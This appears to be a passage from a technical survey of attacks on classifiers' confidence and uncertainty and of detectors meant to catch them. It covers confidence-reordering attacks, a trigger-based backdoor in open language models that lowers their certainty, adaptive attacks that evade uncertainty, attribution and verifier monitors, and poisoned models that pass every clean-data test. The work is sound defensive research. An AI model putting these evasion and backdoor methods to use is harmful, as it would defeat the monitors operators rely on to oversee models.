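Suppose a model makes ten predictions, of which eight are right and the two wrong ones have the lowest confidence. If the model abstains on its two least confident predictions, the eight it keeps are all correct. An attacker then raises the confidence of the two wrong predictions and lowers that of two right ones, so the model abstains on those two right ones. Two of the eight it keeps are now wrong, an error rate of 25%. The model still labels eight of the ten inputs correctly, so its overall accuracy remains 80%, and even an operator who had every true label would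 see no drop in accuracy.

Galil and El-Yaniv tried this on models that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. The attack left the accuracy of one model, EfficientNet, unchanged at 77.67%. They also measured the error rate when the model keeps only its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off from keeping very few to keeping all. An attacker with full access to the model could raise this average from 6.9% to 55.3%. Almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were then wrong.

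An attack like this needs smaller changes than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to push the image across a decision boundary. In that test the average change to a pixel was about 0.0026 of the brightness range, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the image might undo part of the attack's effect. But the attack also worked without access to the model. It then used larger changes, about 0.029, and raised EfficientNet's average error to 30.1%.

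The attacker needs to know which answers are right before deciding which confidences to raise, although another accurate model could supply a good guess. Some attackers wouldn't need to know this. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applications its model is most confident about. Someone who wanted to ruin the lender could raise the confidence of every approval, right or wrong.

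Using several versions of the model does not reliably protect it. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an ensemble of five networks without access to it. The ensemble's average error rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the attacker practised on networks of the same design, and to 29.1% when the attacker practised on other designs. The error of a single network of the same design rose from 7.0% to 45.7%, so the ensemble was only somewhat more resilient.

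Ledda and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. In their tests on CIFAR-10, ensembles were the least robust of the methods tested and dropout tended to be the most robust. With changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range, the attack cut the disagreement within an ensemble of five to around a millionth, about a hundred times lower than with dropout. The two studies are compatible, because one compares ensembles with single networks and the other compares them with dropout. Schweighofer and colleagues found that disagreement within an ensemble exposed attacks on one of its members, but Ledda and colleagues' attacker nearly eliminated that disagreement by targeting all the members together.

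Another test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from classes the model had never seen. Without an attack, the uncertainty scores picked out the unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the attacker made larger changes to the unfamiliar images, the system began to reject the familiar ones first.

Underconfidence attacks are less tested and may be harder to carry out without changing the label. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) examined overconfidence and underconfidence attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as payments between accounts. Overconfidence attacks pushed confidence to nearly 1. Existing underconfidence attacks did poorly, partly because lowering the probability of the top answer often changed the label to the second most likely answer.

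### A backdoor that changes only uncertainty

Attackers can also build the manipulation into a model before anyone uses it. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in four open language models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. When a multiple-choice question contained the trigger, the model gave the same answer but with much less confidence, spreading its probability almost evenly over the options with that answer only slightly ahead. It behaved normally on questions without the trigger.

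The backdoor needed only 2,000 training questions. With a short piece of text as the trigger, it raised uncertainty on 100% of the test questions in three of the four models and on 97.2% in the other. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, the rate stayed high for three models but fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B. These rates measure how often uncertainty rose, not how much it rose.

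Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Further training on clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Removing suspicious words from the prompt cut it to 98%, and deleting the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero cut it to 76.8%.

ConfGuard looks for long runs of near-certain tokens, so it would miss this backdoor, which makes the model less certain. A monitor that flags high uncertainty would raise an alarm, but anyone who checked the answer would find it no worse than usual. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to define when a model writes freely, since there may be many good ways to continue.

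### What adversarial training repairs

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Developers use it to protect a model's answers, but it also partly protects the model's uncertainty estimates. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) explain why for each direction of attack in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*.

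In a model with two classes, uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary. A model that resists being pushed across the boundary also resists being pushed up to it, which limits underconfidence attacks. Overconfidence attacks become harder because adversarial training makes a model less confident to begin with. If the true probability of a class is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β, the best output for the model under attack is

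α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model should give a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.9. Its entropy is then 0.47 instead of 0.33, so an attacker who wants the model to look certain has to lower the entropy by more. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and defender.

The researchers then attacked 23 adversarially trained image classifiers and measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy they could produce for each image. For the CIFAR-10 models, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, and the maximum possible entropy is 2.30. One other model had a gap of only 0.15, but they called this figure unreliable because their type of attack is known to work badly on that design.

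The protection is partial. In one test, the attacker made images of unfamiliar classes look more certain, with changes of up to 8/255. The AUROC for telling them from familiar images fell from 0.82 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than guessing, for another. Galil and El-Yaniv had found that adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. The results probably differ because their attack only needs to change the order of the confidences, which it can do even when each one can move only a little.

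A model that is less confident under attack is also less confident on ordinary inputs. One of the CIFAR-10 models classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but its average confidence on them was only about 0.6. An operator who set an alarm for any confidence below 0.6 would get many alarms about correct answers, and would have to choose a new threshold for each model.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

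Even with adversarial training, classifiers still make many mistakes under attack. Detection has less of an advantage over classification than it seems to, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, not recover the right answer. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size e can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2, though a very slow one.

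The proof defines robustness for a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance e on an original image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A classifier can't reject anything, so it is robust at distance e/2 only if it gives the correct label to every image within e/2 of x.

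Given an image z, the new classifier runs the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the images within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance e on x, and an attacker has changed x into z, moving it by at most e/2. The new classifier always labels z correctly:

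1. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within e of x and the detector never gives a wrong label there.
2. If the detector rejects z, the search can't come back empty. The original image x is within e/2 of z, and the detector accepts x.
3. The search might find some other accepted image, w, before it finds x. But w is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, so w is at most e from x. The detector accepts w, so its label for w must be correct too.

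If the detector is robust at distance e on 90% of images, the new classifier is therefore robust at distance e/2 on at least 90% of them. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at e.

Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's results are believable. If someone reports a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust on 90% of images at a distance of 8/255, the result implies that a classifier exists that is robust on 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data was robust on about 79%.

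Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to get a cautious estimate of robustness. One CIFAR-10 detector missed up to 19% of attacks, flagged up to 20% of harmless images and had an ordinary error rate of 5%, so its estimated robustness was at least 56%. At half the distance, the best known classifier was robust on only 10% of images.

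For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied the existence of a classifier that was slow but more robust than the best then known, usually by a wide margin. Tramèr thought the inventors had more likely overestimated their detectors than unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers had since broken several of the detectors. The detector with the 56% figure was tested against adaptive attacks, but they were probably too weak.

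The theorem doesn't prove that any of the 12 results is wrong, because it ignores computing time. For a neural network, searching every image within e/2 is too slow to be practical, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if nobody can build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use this kind of extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that what limits robustness seems to be a lack of training data. The classifier constructed in the proof needs no more data than the detector did.

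Results for provably robust methods closely match the theorem. The best such classifier he found was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images to perturbations of up to 4/255, and the best such detector was robust on 37% to perturbations of up to 8/255.

The theorem also applies only where the size of a change behaves like a distance, so that two changes of size e/2 never add up to more than e. Stickers and patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't have this property. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors or malicious prompts either, because the attacker isn't limited to small changes. And it concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector can fail Tramèr's check and still catch attackers who don't know about it.

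### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Some recent studies routinely test against adaptive attackers. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, used four attacks in its final evaluation that each tried to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. The evaluation used the same images and random starting points for every version of the detector, so differences in the results couldn't come from luck in the attack.

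In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give the clearest recent figures for simple uncertainty scores. They attacked each detector directly on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (larger photographs), changing each pixel by at most 8/255. One detector used confidence, another used energy (a score based on all of the model's raw outputs), and a third used the distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images.

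The researchers' own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They trained it to recover the correct label from images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. In use, the system raises an alarm if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

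| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Distance from training data | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

At that threshold, a detector that flagged images at random would catch 5% of attacks, so the three simple scores did worse than chance. The AUROC for confidence on CIFAR-10 was 0.03, so the model was nearly always more confident on attacked images than on ordinary ones. An operator could also flag very high confidence, but an attacker who knew this would presumably aim for an ordinary level instead.

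The verifier is an improvement, and its results pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10 it missed 61% of attacks and flagged 5% of harmless images, and the classifier it worked with was wrong on 7%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves about 27%, far below the accuracy that robust classifiers already achieve at half the distance, so there is no reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak.

The verifier is still far from a reliable alarm. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms on CIFAR-10 would be real. A stricter threshold that flags 1% of harmless images would catch 21.5% of attacks, and about 2% of the alarms would be real.

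The verifier did about as well against two other attacks that also limited the change to each pixel, although it hadn't trained on them. It did worse against an attack that limited the total change to the image, catching 62% of these on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN. An attacker who can choose the type of change would therefore limit the total change rather than the change to each pixel.

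Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested which parts of their method mattered. During training, they made the attacked images more convincing by using "signatures", patterns of internal activity typical of each class. Without the signatures, the verifier detected attacks slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83 instead of 0.79 on CIFAR-10. The signatures mainly helped its accuracy on clean images. But when Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the training on detector-aware attacks, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in the run they examined. The verifier works because it was trained against adaptive attackers, and it may need more training whenever they change their methods.

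The same collapse occurs outside image classification. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) studied attackers who hide stolen data in embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. One anomaly detector's AUROC fell from 1.000 against random noise to zero against an attacker who knew the detector and made changes of the same size as the noise.

### What remains of detection

Detectors can still catch attackers who don't know about them, but how often depends on the attack. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector based on distance from the training data caught one attack 92.3% of the time and another 91.4%, but a third only 16.8%. An operator who had tested it on only the first two would have greatly overestimated it.

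A detector can also force the attacker to make larger changes, as dropout did in 2017. How much this helps depends on whether anyone looks at the inputs. A person might notice a heavily altered digit on a cheque, but nobody is likely to check each of the million images a service handles in a day.

Keeping a detector secret sometimes helps more than it did in the 2017 experiments. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested attacks on 60 versions of software that recognises faked faces. With full access to a detector, the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average, but they transferred poorly to detectors the attacker hadn't seen. An operator could therefore benefit from keeping a monitor's details private and making it differ from publicly available ones. This protection would weaken if the details leaked, or if an attacker could learn enough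 by sending queries and watching which ones set off the alarm.

Another option is to calculate a limit on the damage an attack could do, without detecting the attack. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates how badly a model's calibration could deteriorate under any change to its input up to a given size, without retraining the model. It produced usable limits across 11 medical imaging tasks. A hospital could use such a limit to decide how much to rely on the model's confidence when choosing which scans a doctor should check. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change a scan by more than the chosen size.

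## Do feature attributions look different on attacked inputs?

An attack that keeps a model's confidence normal may still make it rely on the wrong parts of its input. Feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributes to the output, might reveal this. If a slight change to a photograph switches the model's label from "cat" to "dog", different pixels should matter, and a monitor could look for patterns of scores that ordinary photographs rarely produce.

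### Two ways to score a feature

Leave-one-out attribution removes one feature at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's chosen class falls:

φ_i(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x₍ᵢ₎)

Here f_c(x) is the probability of the chosen class c for input x, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the same input with feature i replaced by a neutral value, such as zero.

Integrated gradients works by moving the whole input gradually from a neutral baseline u, such as a black image, to its actual value x. At each point along the way, the method measures how quickly the output F would change if only feature i changed. The score is the average of these rates, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

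IG_i(x) = (x_i − u_i) ∫₀¹ ∂_iF(u + α(x − u)) dα

Suppose a model estimates the probability of fraud from three yes-or-no features: a new device (x₁), a foreign card (x₂) and a large amount (x₃).

F(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃

A payment with a new device, a foreign card and a large amount gets a probability of 0.9. Without the new device it would get 0.4, so leave-one-out gives that feature a score of 0.5. Without either the foreign card or the large amount it would get 0.6, because each matters only when the other is present, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0.3. Integrated gradients instead splits a single 0.3 between the two.

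| Feature | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Foreign card | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Large amount | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients scores always add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline, here 0.9 − 0.1. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to any particular value. Both methods are valid, but a threshold chosen for one would make no sense for the other.

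### An unusual map or an unstable one

The scores for all the pixels of an image form an attribution map. A monitor can compare this map with those of ordinary inputs, ideally from the same class, to measure how unusual it is. Or it can add a little random noise to the input, compute a second map, and measure how much the scores change.

These measurements can disagree. An image with a printed patch that fools the model may have a very unusual map, with nearly all the high scores on the patch, yet noise might hardly move them. Another image may have an ordinary-looking map that changes completely under noise. (Comparing the maps from two versions of a model is a different test, which is more useful for detecting poisoning.)

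Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used the first measurement. They noticed that leave-one-out scores were more spread out on attacked images than on ordinary ones, and suggested that attacks push images into regions where the model's output is unstable. Their detector works as follows:

1. Set each value in the image to zero in turn, and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls.
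2. Find the interquartile range of the scores, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If more than three quarters of the scores are close to zero, the range is close to zero too, however high the others are.
3. Do the same for neurons in the hidden layers, measuring how much each neuron's activity changes. This needs no further runs of the model.
4. Combine the ranges with a simple statistical model (logistic regression) fitted on clean and attacked images.

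Yang and colleagues included the hidden layers to catch attacks that make the model confident in its wrong answer. The spread of the final output's scores is a poor indicator of these attacks, but they found that the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty.

They tested ML-LOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object) with six attacks, using 1,000 attacked images of each type to fit the detector and another 1,000 to test it. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.995 on one CIFAR-10 network and caught 86% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same false-positive rate, Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout uncertainty caught 1%, and the two other detectors caught 55% and 57%.

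The detector performed less well on a CIFAR-100 network. Its AUROC against the same attack was still 0.958, but it caught only 7% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 88% with false alarms on 10% of harmless images, but few busy services could accept that many.

The detector also depends on being fitted to similar attacks. When Yang and colleagues fitted it only on Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-10, it caught 82% of images from one unfamiliar attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 21% from a multi-step attack and 4% from a single-step one. It also struggled when attack confidence varied. After fitting on a mixture, it caught 87% of high-confidence Carlini–Wagner images but only 12% of low-confidence ones. The main experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector.

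### Adding noise to the input

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, used the second measurement, combining the change in attributions with the change in the model's raw class scores. For each input x, the detector does the following:

1. Add random noise to make a second copy, x′.
2. Compute the prediction sensitivity, which is the total change in the raw scores Z: δ₁ = Σ_k |Z_k(x′) − Z_k(x)|.
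3. Compute the attribution sensitivity, which is the total change in the integrated gradients: δ₂ = Σ_i |IG_i(x′) − IG_i(x)|.
4. Compare both numbers with thresholds set on 5,000 clean images.

Most of the paper describes a rule that raises an alarm if either number is abnormal, but one passage requires both to be abnormal. If each threshold alone flags 1% of harmless inputs, the first rule could give an operator false alarms on up to 2% of them, and the second on at most 1%.

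Whether noise affects attacked images more or less than clean ones also depends on the data. It affected them more on MNIST and less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie close to decision boundaries, so noise easily disturbs the model's scores. They suggest that many attacked photographs lie far from both the boundaries and the training data, so a little more noise makes no difference.

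They call the method unsupervised because the thresholds come from clean images alone. But they chose the amount of noise by checking which level best detected attacked images, so the method depends partly on known attacks.

The table gives the average AUROC over several attacks, with changes to each pixel ranging from 8/255 to 64/255 of the brightness range. "Attribution spread" is a simplified version of ML-LOO that uses integrated gradients and only the final output. The MagNet detector learns to reconstruct clean images and flags inputs it reconstructs badly.

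| Data and network | Attribution spread | MagNet | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The attribution spread detected attacks little better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. This suggests that a more spread-out map is not a general sign of attack. It isn't a full test of ML-LOO, though, because ML-LOO also uses hidden layers and examples of attacks, and Yang and colleagues found that it worked best with leave-one-out scores.

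PASA did better on average, but the averages include attacks that make very large changes to the images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught all the images from PGD, a multi-step attack, on the CIFAR-10 ResNet when each pixel could change by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, but only 13% when the limit was 8/255. If one image in 1,000 were attacked with PGD at the lower limit, about 1% of PASA's alarms would be real.

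On ImageNet, PASA's detection rate depended more on the type of attack than on its size. With the same 8/255 limit and ResNet, PASA detected 99% of the PGD images but only 4% of those from a single-step attack. It also did poorly when the attacker limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, with an AUROC of 0.59 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues say it isn't suitable for patches.

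They also tested both methods on a table of network-traffic measurements, where the model has to distinguish normal traffic from intrusions. PASA had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the attribution spread. However, the attacks changed the numbers in the table directly, and real traffic might not be able to produce the resulting combinations of values.

### Do the attributions add anything?

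The change in the model's scores might be enough by itself. For a very simple network, which multiplies each feature by a weight w_i, adds the results and passes the total through a curve, integrated gradients has an exact formula:

IG_i(x) = [F(x) − F(u)] × w_i(x_i − u_i) / Σ_j w_j(x_j − u_j)

Each feature gets a share of the change in output equal to its share of the weighted sum. Bhusal and colleagues use this to argue that attribution sensitivity is roughly proportional to the change in the prediction. In a network where this holds, attributions would add little to a monitor that already measured the prediction.

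Results on deeper networks are less predictable. When the researchers tested each measure separately, prediction sensitivity did better on one CIFAR-10 network, and attribution sensitivity did better on the other, where it almost matched the combined detector. The two measures were about equal on CIFAR-100. The combination was clearly better than either measure alone only on ImageNet. An operator should therefore try the prediction measure first, because it takes less computation, and then check whether the attributions improve on it.

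### Removing the pixels that matter most

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use integrated gradients to compute attributions, black out the pixels with the highest positive scores, and run the model again. If the label changes, they treat the image as suspicious. The idea is that an attack relies on a small number of influential pixels, while a real object provides plenty of other evidence for its label.

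On MNIST, blacking out the top 20% of pixels changed the label of 19% of clean images and between 53% and 72% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. The next table shows the ImageNet results, for which Jha and colleagues removed only 0.4% of the pixels.

| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Single-step attack | 71–76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool (small changes) | 95% |
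| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |
| Printed-style patches | 98–99.7% |

The patches were pictures of a banana, a toaster or a baseball that made the model label the whole image as that object. Most of the high scores fell on the patch, so blacking out those pixels removed the cause of the error. Masking therefore complements PASA, which doesn't work on patches.

The false-positive rate is a serious problem. A third of clean photographs also changed label, so if one image in 1,000 had a patch, only about three alarms in 1,000 would be real. Masking 0.1% of the pixels still changed the label of 18% of clean images. The labels of many ordinary photographs evidently depend on a few pixels, perhaps because the object is small or resembles another class.

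Jha and colleagues save time by testing only the largest mask. They assume that if a smaller mask changes the label, the largest one will too. This holds if removing helpful pixels never makes the model more confident, but in a deep network it can. The label might then change after a small mask and change back after a larger one.

Masking and ML-LOO are also based on somewhat different descriptions of an attack. Jha and colleagues describe influence concentrated in a few pixels, while Yang and colleagues found scores spread more widely. Both could be true of the same image, because the interquartile range ignores the highest scores. But anyone building a monitor to flag "unusual" concentration would need to know which pattern to expect.

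### Attributions also vary on harmless inputs

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared attribution methods on three security tasks and found that the methods often disagreed. In one task, a model flagged a sequence of ten log entries as abnormal. Three methods gave the first entry the highest score, while others gave it a negative one. A security expert with more than ten years' experience said the entry should not have been a top choice. For a detector of malicious PDF files, one method ranked the number of JavaScript elements as the most important feature, while another ranked the time zone of the creation date first.

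Signs of attack also vary with the attribution method and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the spread of the scores separated attacked images from clean ones with plain gradients but not with integrated gradients. The researchers' rules based on median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, flagged high values on MNIST but low values on CIFAR-10. These rules caught 82% of attacks on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, but an operator with new data wouldn't know in advance whether to flag high or low values.

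People didn't find the maps much easier to interpret. Bhusal and colleagues showed two experts the maps for a clean image and an attacked one. One expert saw little difference, while the other noticed that the coloured pixels were more scattered after the attack. Both criticised the explanations, and one wanted them validated before anyone used them to make decisions.

Even a single method can produce different attribution maps for the same input. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two visibly different maps of one photograph, made by running LIME, a popular method based on random sampling, twice on the same model. Gradient-based methods don't have this randomness, but slight camera noise can alter their maps considerably. A monitor that flagged every large change would therefore raise false alarms.

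### Keeping the map normal

Attackers can also change the attribution map without changing the label. In an example from Gan and colleagues, the model still recognised an abacus, but the map no longer related to the abacus. Attacks that change the label while keeping the map close to that of the clean image are a greater danger for a monitor.

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on the CIFAR-10 ResNet against attackers who tried to preserve the attribution map, the raw class scores, or both. Every attack still fooled the classifier. PASA's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.75 when attackers tried to preserve the map, to 0.76 for the raw scores, and to 0.69 for both. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.69 means catching about 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

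The researchers call this result competitive, and it is better than those of the other detectors they tried against the same attack. But a stronger attack could lower the figure further. They also stress that the attacker needs much more time, about 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065. That might discourage someone who has to alter a million images but not someone who needs only one.

Integrated gradients seems harder to imitate than some other methods. In the attack on attributions alone, the important regions of the attacked and clean maps overlapped by only 43% on average. One likely reason is that the scores have to add up to the change in output, so an attacker who changes the output can't leave every score unchanged. According to Bhusal and colleagues, plain gradients are easier to manipulate, as are layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, which both pass the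 output backwards through the network.

### Smoothing the map

Gan and colleagues address unstable attributions with MeTFA, a statistical method that works with any attribution method. It makes several noisy copies of an input, computes an attribution map for each, and estimates each feature's median score across the maps. The median is less sensitive than the average to one or two extreme maps.

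MeTFA can also test whether a feature is reliably important. Suppose a pixel scores above a chosen threshold in nine of ten noisy copies. If its true median were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding it, and the probability of nine or more would be at most

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so MeTFA marks the pixel as important. With eight out of ten, the probability would be 0.055, so the pixel would remain undecided.

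To produce a smoother map, MeTFA computes a confidence interval for each pixel's median and averages only the scores inside it. For RISE, another sampling method, doing this with ten copies cut the average standard deviation under harmless noise from 0.116 to 0.050 (scores run from 0 to 1). Much of the benefit comes from using several copies. Compared with a plain average of the same maps, MeTFA reduced the variation by only another 2% to 11%.

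Gan and colleagues also tested MeTFA on 100 attacked images, where the attacker tried to make the map match a chosen target. The table shows the average difference per pixel between the target and the defender's map, so a higher number means the attacker did worse. CAM uses the activity of a network's hidden layers, LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, and MASK searches for a small region that the prediction depends on.

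| Attribution method | No smoothing | Smoothing, unaware attacker | Smoothing, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Smoothing made manipulation harder in every case, even when the attacker knew exactly how the defender would smooth the maps. The gain was large for CAM and small for MASK. But the test measured the distance between attribution maps, not how many attacks a monitor would catch or how many harmless images it would flag.

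Smoothing helps a monitor that looks for unusual maps, because it removes some of the harmless variation. It may hurt a monitor like PASA, which relies on how the map changes under noise. MeTFA also can't correct an attribution method that consistently highlights the wrong features.

All these experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and most used small images or older photograph classifiers. They are weak evidence about current models, especially since attacks change sensitivity to noise in opposite directions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An operator would need to retest an attribution monitor on the deployed model, using both standard and adaptive attacks.

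### What it costs per input

Reading a confidence score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated it, but leave-one-out needs another run for every value it removes. With three colour values per pixel, that means 3,072 extra runs for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a typical 224 × 224 ImageNet input. Grouping neighbouring pixels would reduce the number of runs but give a coarser map.

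Integrated gradients takes less computation for images because each step gives the rates for all the pixels at once. With 50 steps, one map takes 50 forward and backward passes through the network. PASA needs two maps, which take about 100 passes. Smoothing a single map over ten copies would take 500. A large enough computer could run these passes in parallel.

PASA took about 16 milliseconds per image on the modest graphics processor that Bhusal and colleagues used, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for MagNet. At that speed, PASA would need a little over four hours to check a million images. An operator could save time by computing attributions only for inputs that a faster monitor had already flagged, but would then miss any attack that the faster monitor missed.

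Integrated gradients also requires access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own classifier has that access, but a customer who buys predictions from a supplier usually receives only labels or probabilities. If the supplier returns probabilities, the customer could still use leave-one-out, but it would take thousands of extra queries for each image.

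## Can a change in explanations reveal poisoning that predictions hide?

An operator can check for poisoning by comparing two versions of a model instead of scoring single inputs. After each retraining, the operator averages the new model's feature attributions over a fixed set of reference inputs. The averages, one per feature, form an attribution profile that shows what the model generally relies on. If this profile differs greatly from that of a trusted earlier version, the new training data may have changed how the model decides, even if its accuracy is the same.

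One measure of the difference is the cosine distance between the new profile φ and the trusted profile φ⁰:

S = 1 − (φ · φ⁰) / (‖φ‖ ‖φ⁰‖)

This explanation drift, S, is 0 when both models rely on the features in the same proportions, and 1 when they rely on entirely different features.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that operators need a check of this kind. They prove that a compromised model can pass every test of its predictions on clean data.

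### Coverage, another test of predictions

The tests in question include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and makes the set large enough to include the correct label a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take labelled examples that the model didn't train on. For each one, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1.
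2. Find the value q that 90% of these scores don't exceed.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog then gives both labels, while 90% cat and 10% dog gives only "cat". Coverage, the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label, should stay close to 90% as long as new inputs resemble the examples from step 1.

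### Two models that agree on all clean data

The proof constructs a pair of models that no test of this kind can tell apart:

1. Some feature v is zero in all the clean data. It could be a nonsense word that no ordinary message contains.
2. A reliable model ignores v. A compromised model is identical except that it gives v a weight W.
3. On clean data, the extra term W × v is always zero, so the models produce the same output for every input.
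4. Any test that uses only the clean inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs must therefore give both models the same result.
5. The models differ in their sensitivity to v, and the difference grows with W.
6. In use, an attacker sets v to 1. The compromised model's score shifts by W, and its answer can change from right to wrong.

For example, a spam filter might use two features: x, which measures how suspicious a message's wording is, and v, which is 1 if the message contains the nonsense word and 0 otherwise. The filter computes the score 2x + Wv and blocks the message if the score is above zero. W is 0 in the reliable filter and −8 in the compromised one. The table shows how both filters handle a spam message with x = 1.5.

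| | Reliable filter | Compromised filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on x and v | 2, 0 | 2, −8 |
| Spam without the word | score 3, blocked | score 3, blocked |
| Spam with the word | score 3, blocked | score −5, delivered |
| Explanation drift from the reliable filter | 0 | 0.76 |

A detector given only clean data and the filter's answers would flag both filters equally often, so its true-positive rate would equal its false-positive rate. Inspecting the weights immediately reveals which filter is compromised.

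Shakhovska and colleagues checked the result on an artificial problem with 12 features. Both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage on clean data. When the hidden feature became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. They also showed that v doesn't have to be exactly zero. If it varies only slightly in the clean data, the models' results on the prediction tests differ slightly, while the difference in sensitivity remains large.

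An operator who averaged attributions over clean messages would see the difference between the two filters only with the right type of attribution. Leave-one-out would score the nonsense word as zero in every clean message, for both filters, because the word isn't there to remove. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also score it zero. The proof uses an attribution that measures how much the output would change if the feature changed, which in a linear model is the feature's weight.

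### Testing the idea on poisoned models

Shakhovska and colleagues next poisoned a classifier that predicts from a message's text whether people will forward it heavily, trained on real messages from 11 Telegram channels that report on war. The attacker added a rare text cue to some of the heavily forwarded training messages, and later added the same cue to other messages. Attack success is the share of rarely forwarded messages with the cue that the model labelled as heavily forwarded.

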